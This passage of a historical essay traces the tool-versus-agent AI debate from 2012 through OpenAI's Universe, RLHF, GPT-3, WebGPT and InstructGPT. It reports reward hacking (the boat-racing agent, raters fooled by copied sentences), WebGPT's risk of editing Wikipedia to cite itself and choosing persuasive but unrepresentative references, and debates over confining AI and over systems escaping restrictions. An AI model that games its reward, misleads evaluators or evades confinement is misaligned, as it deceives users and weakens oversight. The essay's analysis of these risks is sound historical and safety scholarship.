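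Gwern accepted that these methods were harder to build and could need much more computation. He called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But he claimed that systems using it would do better in the end, especially on difficult tasks.

The argument is weakest where it moves from training to the finished product. Four of the five levels involve choices inside the developer's computers, and AlphaGo's environment was a simulated board. A Go program that learned by playing itself millions of times can still show the move it rates highest to a human player, who decides whether to play it. So the evidence supports using agent-like methods to make a good tool, but doesn't show that the tool has to act in the world.

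Gwern replied that there is no firm boundary between a program and its surroundings, and suggested that Google Maps might be a "secret agent". It only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic it is predicting. Google also presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps whatever increases usage and advertising revenue.

This stretches the word "agent" too far to be useful here, since it would cover almost any website whose owner tests changes on visitors. The point is still partly right, because a company can optimise a tool for its effect on people even if the tool only displays information. YouTube did this when it switched from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to choosing suggestions with reinforcement learning. The lead researcher, quoted by Gwern, said the change was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two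 years and that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still saw a list of suggestions, but in the terms of the 2012 debate, YouTube had begun to rank messages by their effects on the people who read them.

### Can an agent always do at least as well?

Gwern also gave what he called a "trivial proof" that agents match or beat tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. Where acting doesn't help, the agent can therefore do as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. We can write *T* for the set of strategies that only provide information, *A* for the set of all strategies, and *V* for how well a strategy performs. Every strategy in *T* is also in *A*, so:

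max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

The inequality is true, but it compares the best possible strategies, which training may not find. Gwern therefore assumed that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where acting is useless, and that where acting is useful, it looks far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from experimenting. He also noted that someone could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools would be equally intelligent, since the inequality allows a tie.

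Both assumptions can fail. An assistant that is learning when to book a train and when only to suggest one will book some wrong trains. If those mistakes are expensive, the developer may stop the experiment before the assistant has learned enough. Developers also have limited computing power, and a larger set of strategies usually takes longer to search, so with the same computing power they might build a better tool than agent.

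If *V* measures only speed and accuracy, the proof has no bearing on safety. If *V* also includes the harm a system does, the agent has to decline harmful actions reliably, and its owner has to know that it will. For example, an agent connected to the ticket office has to have learned not to book the wrong train, a mistake that a tool without that connection cannot make.

### What came after GPT-3

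Gwern kept revising the essay, so not all of it counts as a forecast from 2016. The remark about YouTube's new system comes from a 2019 talk. Other passages were written after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In one, Gwern wrote that the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool had seemed "mostly theoretical" to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent. A footnote that mentions GPT-4 describes how easily fluent but wrong answers fool the people who rate them for RLHF.

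GPT-3 supports the essay's conclusion but fits poorly with its intelligence argument. Gwern had described a tool as limited to its best guess from a fixed set of data. GPT-3 learned from a fixed collection of text, without acting in the world, and became far more versatile than that description suggests. But the text included much writing by and about people pursuing goals, so a model that predicted it well could also imitate those people. Gwern added this different route from tool to agent only after seeing an example.

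### General ability from many services

Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that special-purpose software could not replace general intelligence, because the economy contains too many tasks and they keep changing. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought AI could solve this problem by developing the special-purpose software itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) called the result "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services would be able to do anything a general agent could, because one of them would develop new services.

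A customer who wanted a new service would describe it to a development system. That system would ask for clarification, suggest designs, then build and test one. It would later use feedback to upgrade the service. The finished service would do its job but would not contain the components needed to redesign itself.

Drexler's main example was translation. A superb translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and engineering, but its task is to turn one text into another. Training it to be both accurate and efficient would discourage it from spending computation on anything else, so it could have superhuman knowledge without having any plans for the world.

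Drexler's proposal is compatible with most of the intelligence argument. Development systems can choose data, try out network designs and use reinforcement learning, while the products they make stay fixed between upgrades. Drexler also accepted agents as products if they were stable and had limited tasks, but he saw no good reason to build a single agent that did everything and kept modifying itself. No individual service needs every ability, so he thought that combining them all in one system would add difficulty and danger for little benefit.

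Drexler addressed the human bottleneck by distinguishing three ways for people to be involved. They can participate in the work, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. Participation can slow the work down, but guidance and monitoring happen outside it and need not delay it. He was writing about research into AI methods and said that applications in the world raised other concerns, but the distinction also fits the insurance office. An employee who checks each claim is participating, a manager who sets the rules and reviews last week's results is guiding, and an auditor who can suspend the system is monitoring. The office could keep the manager and the auditor with almost no loss of speed, but it would then have an agent, since nobody would be approving each decision.

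Drexler conceded that competition would push people to let AI make fast decisions, such as those in financial trading and missile guidance. He expected people to keep control of strategy, where they have more time and more to lose. If an AI can make excellent decisions, he argued, it can also suggest excellent options, and even a leader in a hurry can pick one from a list. Amdahl's law supports his argument, because ten minutes of human thought adds almost no time to a plan that takes ten years to carry out.

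Drexler also addressed the worry that an adviser would manipulate the person it advises. Suppose a tool can recommend one of two treatments. Treatment A is worth 10 points to a patient who takes it, but only 30% of patients will agree to it. Treatment B is worth 6 points, and 90% will agree. A tool that maximises results gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 5.4, so it recommends B, and it could raise either score by exaggerating the benefits. Drexler proposed scoring each option as if the patient will take it. A then wins by 10 to 6, and exaggeration gains nothing because the score no longer depends on whether the patient agrees.

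This is a clear way to rank plans instead of messages, but the tool may recommend plans that hardly anyone will follow. Drexler was more worried that companies wouldn't use this method. If companies compete for users, the most popular tool may be the one that gives the advice people like to hear.

Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous general agents, and thought that someone would probably build the agents unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then people would have powerful services to help control the agents. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

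### Agents that act on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already proposed a design between a tool and an agent with goals of its own. He described it in a December 2014 post, which also appeared on the AI alignment website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

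Arthur is an agent because it acts without waiting for Hugh. But it doesn't search for whatever action leads to some final outcome. If Hugh would object to a step, Arthur has no reason to take it, even if the step would lead to something Hugh wants.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh doesn't have to rate them himself. This removes the ten-minute check and lets one person oversee many Arthurs. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than the real one could.

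Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the better choice 1 and the other 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposed that Hugh penalise unnecessary caution only slightly. If an unnecessary detour gets 0.995 instead of 0, the expected rating of a detour rises to about 0.995, and Arthur takes it.

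This limits Arthur to decisions that look good to Hugh. A chess-playing Arthur would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good and miss better ones that he doesn't understand. Christiano suggested that Hugh could instead judge the many small decisions about which moves to examine, which together might make the system much cleverer than he is. In exchange for the limitation, Christiano expected milder mistakes. If Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly, whereas an agent with the wrong goal might actively work against him.

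Christiano was least sure whether an intelligent system could work this way without developing goals internally, perhaps to help it predict Hugh. He called this probably the most important question to follow up on.

RLHF resembles Christiano's proposal in using a model of human judgment to decide which outputs are good, though it usually relies on people's quick ratings rather than on what they would think after long reflection. Christiano later worked on learning from human feedback at OpenAI, so he may link this debate to the design of chat assistants. But his proposal lets the AI act, so any effect it had on RLHF would count as the influence of other safety reasoning, not of the tool versus agent argument.

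### What they expected companies to build

Gwern, Christiano and Drexler all expected AI products that act. Gwern predicted that autonomous products, wherever they were good enough, would replace advisers. Christiano thought there was real demand for automation and that approval-directed agents could meet most of it. Drexler expected a wide range of services, some of which would be agents with limited tasks, and expected people to keep making the decisions where speed mattered least. None of them defended Karnofsky's forecast that the most advanced AI would, by default, report its conclusions and stop. The disagreement was now mostly about how broad an agent's goals should be and where people should supervise it.

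None of the three described a company training one model on a huge amount of text and then adapting it to answer almost any question. Matthew Barnett criticised Drexler on this point in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), although Drexler's report had appeared shortly before GPT-2, OpenAI's second large language model. Drexler's ideas did reach people who run AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was still discussing Drexler's picture of AI as an ecology of systems in *Import AI 441* (2026). This is evidence that Clark found the picture useful, but not much evidence about how Anthropic designed its models.

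### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was leading the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell and had begun to support work on AI risk. That September, he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) why he now took the danger more seriously. He gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

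In 2012 he had wondered why so few AI experts shared the Singularity Institute's concerns. He guessed that they had a strong counterargument they hadn't bothered to publish, and he thought it was most likely the distinction between tools and agents. He was encouraged that friends in technical fields often found the idea of tool AI intuitive.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people in machine learning. He came to suspect that their colleagues weren't interested in the institute's questions. *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, gave him a better test, because AI researchers now had a prominent book to criticise. He had expected them to ignore or pan it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and in the criticisms he saw, no AI or machine learning researcher made an argument like his distinction between tools and agents. This made him doubt that the distinction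 was "important at all".

His other reason was technical. As he learned about reinforcement learning, he came to think that building an effective agent this way might be much easier and faster than building an effective tool. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also made it very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions, and he had been counting on people being able to inspect a tool's reasoning. He had known in 2012 that he might be wrong on both points but had thought it unlikely. In the longer document he wrote that the tool approach still had some potential, but that he now saw a greater risk of it proving infeasible.

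Karnofsky had changed his mind about what people could easily build and about what experts believed. He did not withdraw the claim that a tool, if someone could build one, would be safer than an agent. His technical reason also turned out to be a poor guide to the next few years, because developers made the most versatile systems by training them to predict text and then adapting them with reinforcement learning.

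His account is some of the best evidence from this period about the debate's influence. He had invented the term, wanted to find experts who agreed with him, and was meeting people in the field, so he would probably have come across the argument for tools if it had been common among machine learning researchers by 2015. But he was following public reactions to a book about risk and what his friends told him about their colleagues, and a researcher could have favoured tools at work without ever joining that discussion.

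Karnofsky, the best-known advocate of tool AI, had largely stepped back from the idea before large language models existed, so his later seat on OpenAI's board is not good evidence that he argued for tools there. Developers could still have found the argument in his 2012 post, which remained online. But a developer who followed the debate as far as 2016 would also have found Gwern's case that agents would outcompete tools and Karnofsky's admission that tools might not be feasible. Someone persuaded by those would have had a reason to start preparing for agents.

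## 2015 to 2020: laboratories move from game-playing agents to language models

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory at the end of 2015, and its first plans were to build agents. In its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) proposed to measure progress by "how well an agent can achieve its user's intended goal" in many different environments. One team would get an off-the-shelf robot to do housework, and another would build a single agent that could play a wide range of games. The language project also aimed to build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary words and ask about anything ambiguous.

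By 2020 OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-3, which only continued text. When the people involved explained the move from agents to language models, both then and later, they gave reasons other than the 2012 arguments for tool AI. The simplest was that their agents had trouble learning.

### A program with a screen and a mouse

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, which let a program use a computer as a person does. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes how the agent receives the screen as a grid of pixels, up to 60 times a second, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. In many of the games, another program reads the score off the screen and passes it to the agent as a reward.

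OpenAI released Universe, a collection of about a thousand games and browser tasks. It wanted one agent to learn from all of them and then quickly master a task it had never seen. AlphaGo could beat the world champion at Go, but it could not play a different board game after being told the rules. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply their experience to new problems.

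The time his colleagues had spent on the project led Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, to suggest in *Import AI* that AI's new "strategic battleground" was environments and computation, not static datasets (Clark, 2016). This was close to the opposite of what worked, since GPT-3 would learn from a static dataset.

Several people credited on Universe later built language models. Dario Amodei worked on the first agents. Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-1, helped connect the games, and Tom Brown, later the first author of the GPT-3 paper, worked on human demonstrations. Five years earlier, Amodei had listened to Karnofsky argue for a machine that only reports, but this evidently didn't deter him from training agents. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no safety reason for or against letting a program act.

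### Too few rewards to learn from

Andrej Karpathy's project within Universe trained agents to use web pages. The 80 simplest tasks ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a mock email program. A harder task was to search for a flight on a saved copy of a real website, which prevented the agent from booking real flights.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to succeed sometimes, or it has nothing to learn from. *Learning to Navigate the Web*, a later paper on the same kind of task, describes a flight-booking page with about 100 elements. If a booking took five correct clicks in a row, an agent clicking at random would succeed about once in 100⁵, or 10 billion, attempts. Every other attempt would earn zero reward, so the agent couldn't tell which ones came close, a problem researchers call sparse reward. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning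 on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, explained that a single mistake can ruin a sequence of actions, and that learning stagnates if the agent never finds a sequence that works.

Games that award points often are much easier. After an hour of training, a Universe agent could win a 21-point game of Pong by 17 points, while people playing at the same speed lost by 11.

Researchers could also start training an agent by having it copy people. OpenAI did this for some browser tasks that its agents couldn't learn by trial and error. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues had crowdworkers invent tasks and demonstrate them on real websites. But demonstrations take time to collect, and one flight-booking page alone allowed more than 14 million different instructions.

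Text prediction avoids the problem of sparse reward because a model reading a 500-word article can compare its guess with the actual next word about 500 times, and developers can use every comparison to improve it. If the articles are about travel, the model also learns what a return ticket is and why the second date has to come after the first. An agent built on that model doesn't have to click at random to find out what a box marked "Return" is for.

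Karpathy made this argument himself in 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the field's years of training agents on games a "misstep" that early OpenAI shared. He had been suspicious of games and had chosen web pages instead because he wanted an agent that could do an accountant's work. But he now thought his own project had also come far too early, because the reward was too sparse and the agents lacked the knowledge of the world that a language model gets from its training text. Developers of computer-using agents now start from a language model, which he considers necessary.

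Karpathy had nine years of hindsight, but OpenAI had already reported "difficult exploration problems" on browser tasks in the original announcement. His account explains why language models came before useful agents without referring to danger, and it predicts that developers would return to agents as soon as the models were good enough.

### Rewards that nobody can write down

Agents that did learn sometimes learned the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), published two weeks after Universe, describes an agent in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

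For many tasks there isn't even a score to get wrong. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Instead of writing a formula for success, they showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then trained a second network to predict the answers:

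P(a person prefers clip A to clip B) = e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. If it assigns 2 to A and 1 to B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The researchers adjusted the network to fit people's choices, while the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips. Amodei, Christiano and Ray reported in *Learning from human preferences* that a handwritten reward function produced a much less elegant flip.

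This method became RLHF, and worry about safety was one of the reasons for developing it. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the concern that the objectives of AI systems might not match human values. The book also discusses tool AI, but they did not cite it for that. They trained only agents, which played Atari games or moved simulated bodies, and their remedy for bad goals was to give the agents better ones. They also had the ordinary engineering aim of making reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks.

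### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's turn to language started with a separate line of work. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, in which Radford and his colleagues combined the transformer, a kind of neural network well suited to text, with training on large amounts of unlabelled writing. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) recommended the method because GPT-1 did better than earlier systems on a varied set of language tasks. OpenAI hoped that others would try the idea on larger and more diverse datasets.

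GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with up to 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. It could do some tasks, such as summarising, without being trained for them. OpenAI held back the largest version for about nine months because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. This precaution concerned when to release a finished model, not how to design one. It also had little in common with the case for tools, since GPT-2 took no actions and OpenAI was worried about what people would do with its text. Karnofsky and Tallinn had had a similar worry about the owner of a reporting machine.

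In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI published what they called scaling laws. They found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Amodei illustrated the pattern with made-up round numbers, in which each doubling of the model's size lowers the error by 0.1. Particular abilities can appear much more suddenly. He said that a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the answer right 70% or 80% of the time.

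This was a great advantage for a laboratory deciding where to spend its money. With text, OpenAI could estimate in advance how much a larger model would improve, whereas nobody could have said how much more computing power the flight-booking agent needed, or whether any amount would be enough. OpenAI built GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. The reason it gave in the paper was that larger models did better on many tasks after seeing only a few examples.

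### Human feedback reaches language

In September 2019, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined the two lines of work by applying the backflip method to a mid-sized version of GPT-2. People chose the best of four pieces of text instead of comparing two video clips. The paper's authors included Amodei, Christiano, Radford and Brown.

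The researchers had to stop GPT-2 from drifting into gibberish that happened to score well. They did it by subtracting a penalty:

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

The predicted human rating is *r*, and π and ρ are how likely the newly trained model and the original model, respectively, are to write the text. With β at 0.1, the setting they used for news summaries, a text that had become 1,000 times more likely lost about 0.7 points. The model could change its style only if people liked the result enough to outweigh the penalty.

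With 5,000 comparisons, GPT-2 learned to write more cheerful or more vivid prose, and people preferred the result to the original model's writing more than 80% of the time. For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 from the untrained model. But raters also preferred the copied sentences to human-written summaries, 84% of the time for news articles and 96% for Reddit posts. The researchers disagreed with the raters and suspected that, in a hurry, they were only checking whether a sentence appeared in the article. This was a harmless example of what Yudkowsky had warned about in 2012, that a program scored on its messages would learn whatever the scoring rewarded.

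Ziegler and colleagues gave both capability and safety reasons for the work. On capability, they argued that copying examples doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, and that the goal of a conversation is hard to define without the person who is having it. On safety, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both co-authors, had proposed ways for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do, and these methods need models that can discuss things with people. In one of them, debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that it wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which it considered key to learning about human values. A year later, in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI again described the research as part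 of its safety work.

One accident shows that the researchers worried about training going wrong unnoticed. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so GPT-2 learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind that people had rated lowest. The team was asleep and found out only when training had finished. They proposed a cord like the one on Toyota's assembly lines, which would let any rater stop the training. The researchers did not conclude, as an advocate of tool AI might have, that the accident did no damage because GPT-2 could only write.

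### What the founders remember

Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, Clark and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders released in 2024, Amodei said RLHF was the whole reason for scaling up the language models, because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Others recalled an old fear that a powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. A model that had learned from human writing would have to absorb some of what people take for granted. The co-founders also remembered doing the scaling work inside the safety team that Amodei had started, partly because they expected forecasts of AI progress to get people to take safety seriously.

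If this is right, a concern about safety helped decide what kind of system OpenAI built and how large it was, not just what limits to put on the finished product. But the account may reflect hindsight, since RLHF was standard throughout the industry by 2024 and was easy to remember as the plan all along. Anthropic also sells language models and recruits people who worry about AI, and both are easier if people believe scaling up was a safety project from the start.

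Papers from the time support a weaker version of Amodei's account. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues published a safety reason for combining human feedback with language models, more than three years before Anthropic had a chat assistant to sell. Amodei also told the journalist Karen Hao that year that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. But "the whole reason" is too strong. Nothing in GPT-1's launch text connects it to RLHF, and Ziegler and colleagues gave capability as a reason alongside safety. They thought the quality of the human ratings, rather than GPT-2's intelligence, was the limiting factor in their disappointing summaries. They did say that language models were unlikely to be ready for the full version of methods like debate, which is probably the closest the paper comes to what Amodei remembered.

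Some critics in the AI safety community find the founders' account self-serving. They say Amodei's group pushed language models forward as fast as it could, published the scaling laws where competitors could use them, and developed the technique that made the models fit to sell, while describing all of this as safety work. According to Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale as fast as possible and then delay the release, to give it a lead over less careful rivals. OpenAI offered outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of describing it, and other laboratories soon began building large models of their own.

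The critics are more convincing about effects than about motives, since a researcher can sincerely want a better model for safety experiments and still speed up the whole field by building it. If safety was only a cover, even the weaker version of the founders' account is wrong, and ambition and good results better explain these years. Neither possibility supports the view that the tool/agent debate shaped the choice of language models, because neither the founders nor their critics describe that choice as one against agents.

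### Karnofsky's seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. In return, Karnofsky, who had coined the term "tool AI", joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. None of these stated aims concerned tool AI. He had publicly stepped back from the tool/agent distinction six months earlier, so it would have been odd for him to join the board to promote it. OpenAI was training agents on games when he arrived, and Open Philanthropy did not object to this in its explanation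 of the grant.

Open Philanthropy planned to check each year whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Very little has been made public about whether it had. People close to the funder have since described Karnofsky as making room for safety and governance concerns and urging the other leaders to spend time on them. According to a second-hand report, his presence also led to improvements that confidentiality agreements keep private. Those improvements could be of many kinds, but board members more often influence budgets, hiring and release decisions than what a network is trained to predict.

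Karnofsky's informal contacts may have mattered more. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, later Anthropic's president. The people who built GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore had a chance to hear the case for tool AI, whether or not it affected their designs.

### An argument they knew and did not use

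Because these researchers knew the argument, its absence from their papers is more telling than it would be otherwise. Neither of the human-feedback papers cites it, although both discuss safety. The debate method comes closest to the argument, since its AI systems only talk and a person decides which is right. But its inventors valued it as a way to train systems that are hard to judge and hoped it would teach those systems to do what people want, and they did not offer it as a reason to keep AI from acting.

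OpenAI also gave up little by turning to text. Its browser agents barely worked, so it lost no product by shelving them. It continued with agents that did work, training a team of them to play the video game *Dota 2* and teaching a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, both while Amodei's colleagues were scaling up GPT-2. OpenAI would hardly have kept those projects going if it had been persuaded that AI should leave action to people. DeepMind, whose founders had been exposed to the same debate, stayed with game-playing agents for longer, which suggests that knowing the argument did not push developers in one direction.

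Amodei did worry about agents. In the 2022 interview he described a common fear, which he thought was reasonable, that AI systems would become more capable than people, have "a large amount of agency", and use it in ways that nobody wanted and nobody could stop. His response was to study large models and learn how to change their objectives. He compared the models to infrastructure, like a cluster of computers, whose safety depends on what developers build on top. On that view, a base model is a starting point for many kinds of system, including agents.

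The GPT-3 paper also treated text prediction as something to build on. In discussing its limits, Brown and his co-authors suggested that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as just making predictions. They listed reinforcement learning and learning goals from people among the promising next steps.

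## 2021 to 2022: language models become question answerers and chat assistants

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was the first language model to reach a mass audience. It only wrote text, and took none of the goal-directed actions that Brown and his co-authors had in mind. In its first months it could not open a web page, although many users thought it could. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, described people pasting in a link and asking for a summary, which ChatGPT would write as though it had read the page.

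OpenAI had trained a language model to browse the web almost a year before, so its choice in 2022 is a better test of the tool/agent argument than its earlier move to text. At the time of that move, its browser agents barely worked and it had little to give up.

### A browser with ten commands

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to look things up before answering. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, ordinary software gave the model a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text on the current page. The model replied with one of ten commands:

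| Command | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Search | Sent a query to Microsoft's Bing and displayed the results |
| Click on a link | Opened the page |
| Find in page | Moved to the next occurrence of some text |
| Quote | Saved a passage as a reference |
| Scroll down, scroll up, top, back | Moved around the page or returned to the last one |
| End and answer | Stopped browsing so that the model could write its answer |
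| End without answering | Skipped a question as nonsensical or controversial |

The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of its earlier steps. The software ignored anything the model wrote that wasn't a command.

WebGPT's browsing setup was an agent scaffold, and nobody approved the individual commands. But the person who asked the question got only an answer with references, so WebGPT was an agent while it browsed and an oracle to its user. The people who debated tool and agent AI in 2012 had hardly discussed this combination.

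The researchers used four training methods:

1. **Copying people.** Contractors answered questions using the same commands, through a version of the browser with buttons. The researchers collected about 6,000 of these demonstrations and trained GPT-3 to issue the commands that the contractors had chosen.
2. **Learning what people prefer.** People compared pairs of the model's answers to the same question, about 21,500 pairs in all. The researchers used around 16,000 of them to train a reward model, which predicted the preferences, and kept the rest for testing.
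3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model browsed and answered, and the reward model scored the result.
4. **Picking the best of many.** The model answered each question up to 64 times, and the reward model selected one answer.

People preferred answers from reinforcement learning to answers from copying alone 58% of the time. Picking the best of 64 answers did better, at 68%, and adding reinforcement learning to that brought little benefit. The best version of WebGPT therefore learned to browse entirely by copying people, without reinforcement learning, and used human feedback only to choose which of its answers to show.

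Evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to those written by human contractors 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. It did less well on questions that invite people to repeat a misconception, where 75% of its answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative. When asked whether a wish will come true if you dream about it, WebGPT found an unreliable page and answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

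The references let evaluators check an answer without researching the subject themselves. But Nakano and colleagues warned that their method also rewarded the model for choosing references that evaluators would find convincing, even if these did not fairly represent the evidence. Yudkowsky's discussion of explanations had raised a similar concern.

### Keeping the model away from forms

None of the ten commands lets the model type into a form on a web page. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit as a reference. Even if no contractor had ever done this, reinforcement learning would probably encourage it once the model happened to do it.

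WebGPT's developers considered the risk from the system itself very low, because it could only query Bing and follow existing links. They cited Max Harms's science fiction novel *Crystal Society* for the possibility that a capable enough system might get around such restrictions, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the danger from much more capable models. They concluded that the more capable a model is, the stronger the proof of safety should be before it is connected to the web, whether for training or for use. They also suggested tripwires, one of the methods Sotala and Yampolskiy had collected for confining oracles.

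The people building this language model thus knew the writing on oracles, and they cited it when explaining a limit on how the model could act. But they had decided to build a question answerer for other reasons, mainly to study how to make language models truthful.

The limit probably did little harm to WebGPT's answers. WebGPT couldn't log in to a site, search a library catalogue or post a question to an expert, but people rarely need to do those things to answer questions such as why some words are rude. Nobody measured the effect, and it can't be estimated from the 56% result because the contractors had to use the same commands.

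The researchers could have limited WebGPT more strictly by giving it a saved copy of many web pages, like the saved flight-booking site in Karpathy's project. That would have kept its mistakes from affecting anyone, but its answers would have gone out of date. They chose the live web, where even following a link can occasionally have side effects, such as logging a user out of a badly designed site.

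Hilton (2022), one of the project's leaders, discussed this tradeoff soon afterwards in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He considered the objection that WebGPT would encourage researchers to let AI "out of the box". He argued that the more capable an AI is, the less access it needs to cause harm, so only very heavy restrictions would provide much safety, and he found it hard to justify hindering research that much. This is unusually direct evidence on one sign of influence, how much developers would give up for safety, because Hilton accepted a restriction that barely hindered research but argued against ones that would hinder it heavily.

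Hilton did want researchers to think carefully before training models on tasks that "actually require real-world side effects", which an advocate of tool AI would have liked. He proposed a "pure-text assistant" that would do any reasonable task through text-based interfaces, as long as the task didn't need such effects. This comes closest to a plan for tool AI of anything OpenAI's researchers wrote about their designs in these two years. But it was a personal proposal, and avoiding side effects was only a limit on its scope. Hilton's aim was to eliminate "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be wrong when the model could have known better. He saw this as practice for aligning more powerful systems later.

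Critics on LessWrong were not satisfied. One called WebGPT "reinforcement learning on the internet" and thought it was close to the worst direction AI research could take, because it rewarded a model for being resourceful where its actions might have permanent effects. The critic thought OpenAI should set an example by keeping its models confined.

Christiano, who had suggested the project with Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He thought that an AI capable of causing a catastrophe with a web browser could very likely cause one without it. A laboratory that denied its models web access would also need more intelligent models to do the same work. He considered intelligence the greater danger, so he preferred a less intelligent model with more freedom to act. He recalled discussing the risk with the WebGPT team and telling them that the case for concern was very weak. He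 believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if that case had been stronger.

So people at OpenAI knew the argument for confinement, discussed it and mostly rejected it. Karnofsky had wanted an extremely capable predictor that took no actions, while Christiano preferred a weaker system that did more.

### What customers wanted from GPT-3

OpenAI's commercial models often didn't do what people asked, which was a more basic problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued the text with three more requests for stories, while OpenAI's new model, InstructGPT, started writing about the frog.

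OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps, with help from about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's responses to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to increase the reward model's scores for the responses.

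People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was first given examples of good answers. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

It also hedged. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told the contractors who rated its answers to reward humility.

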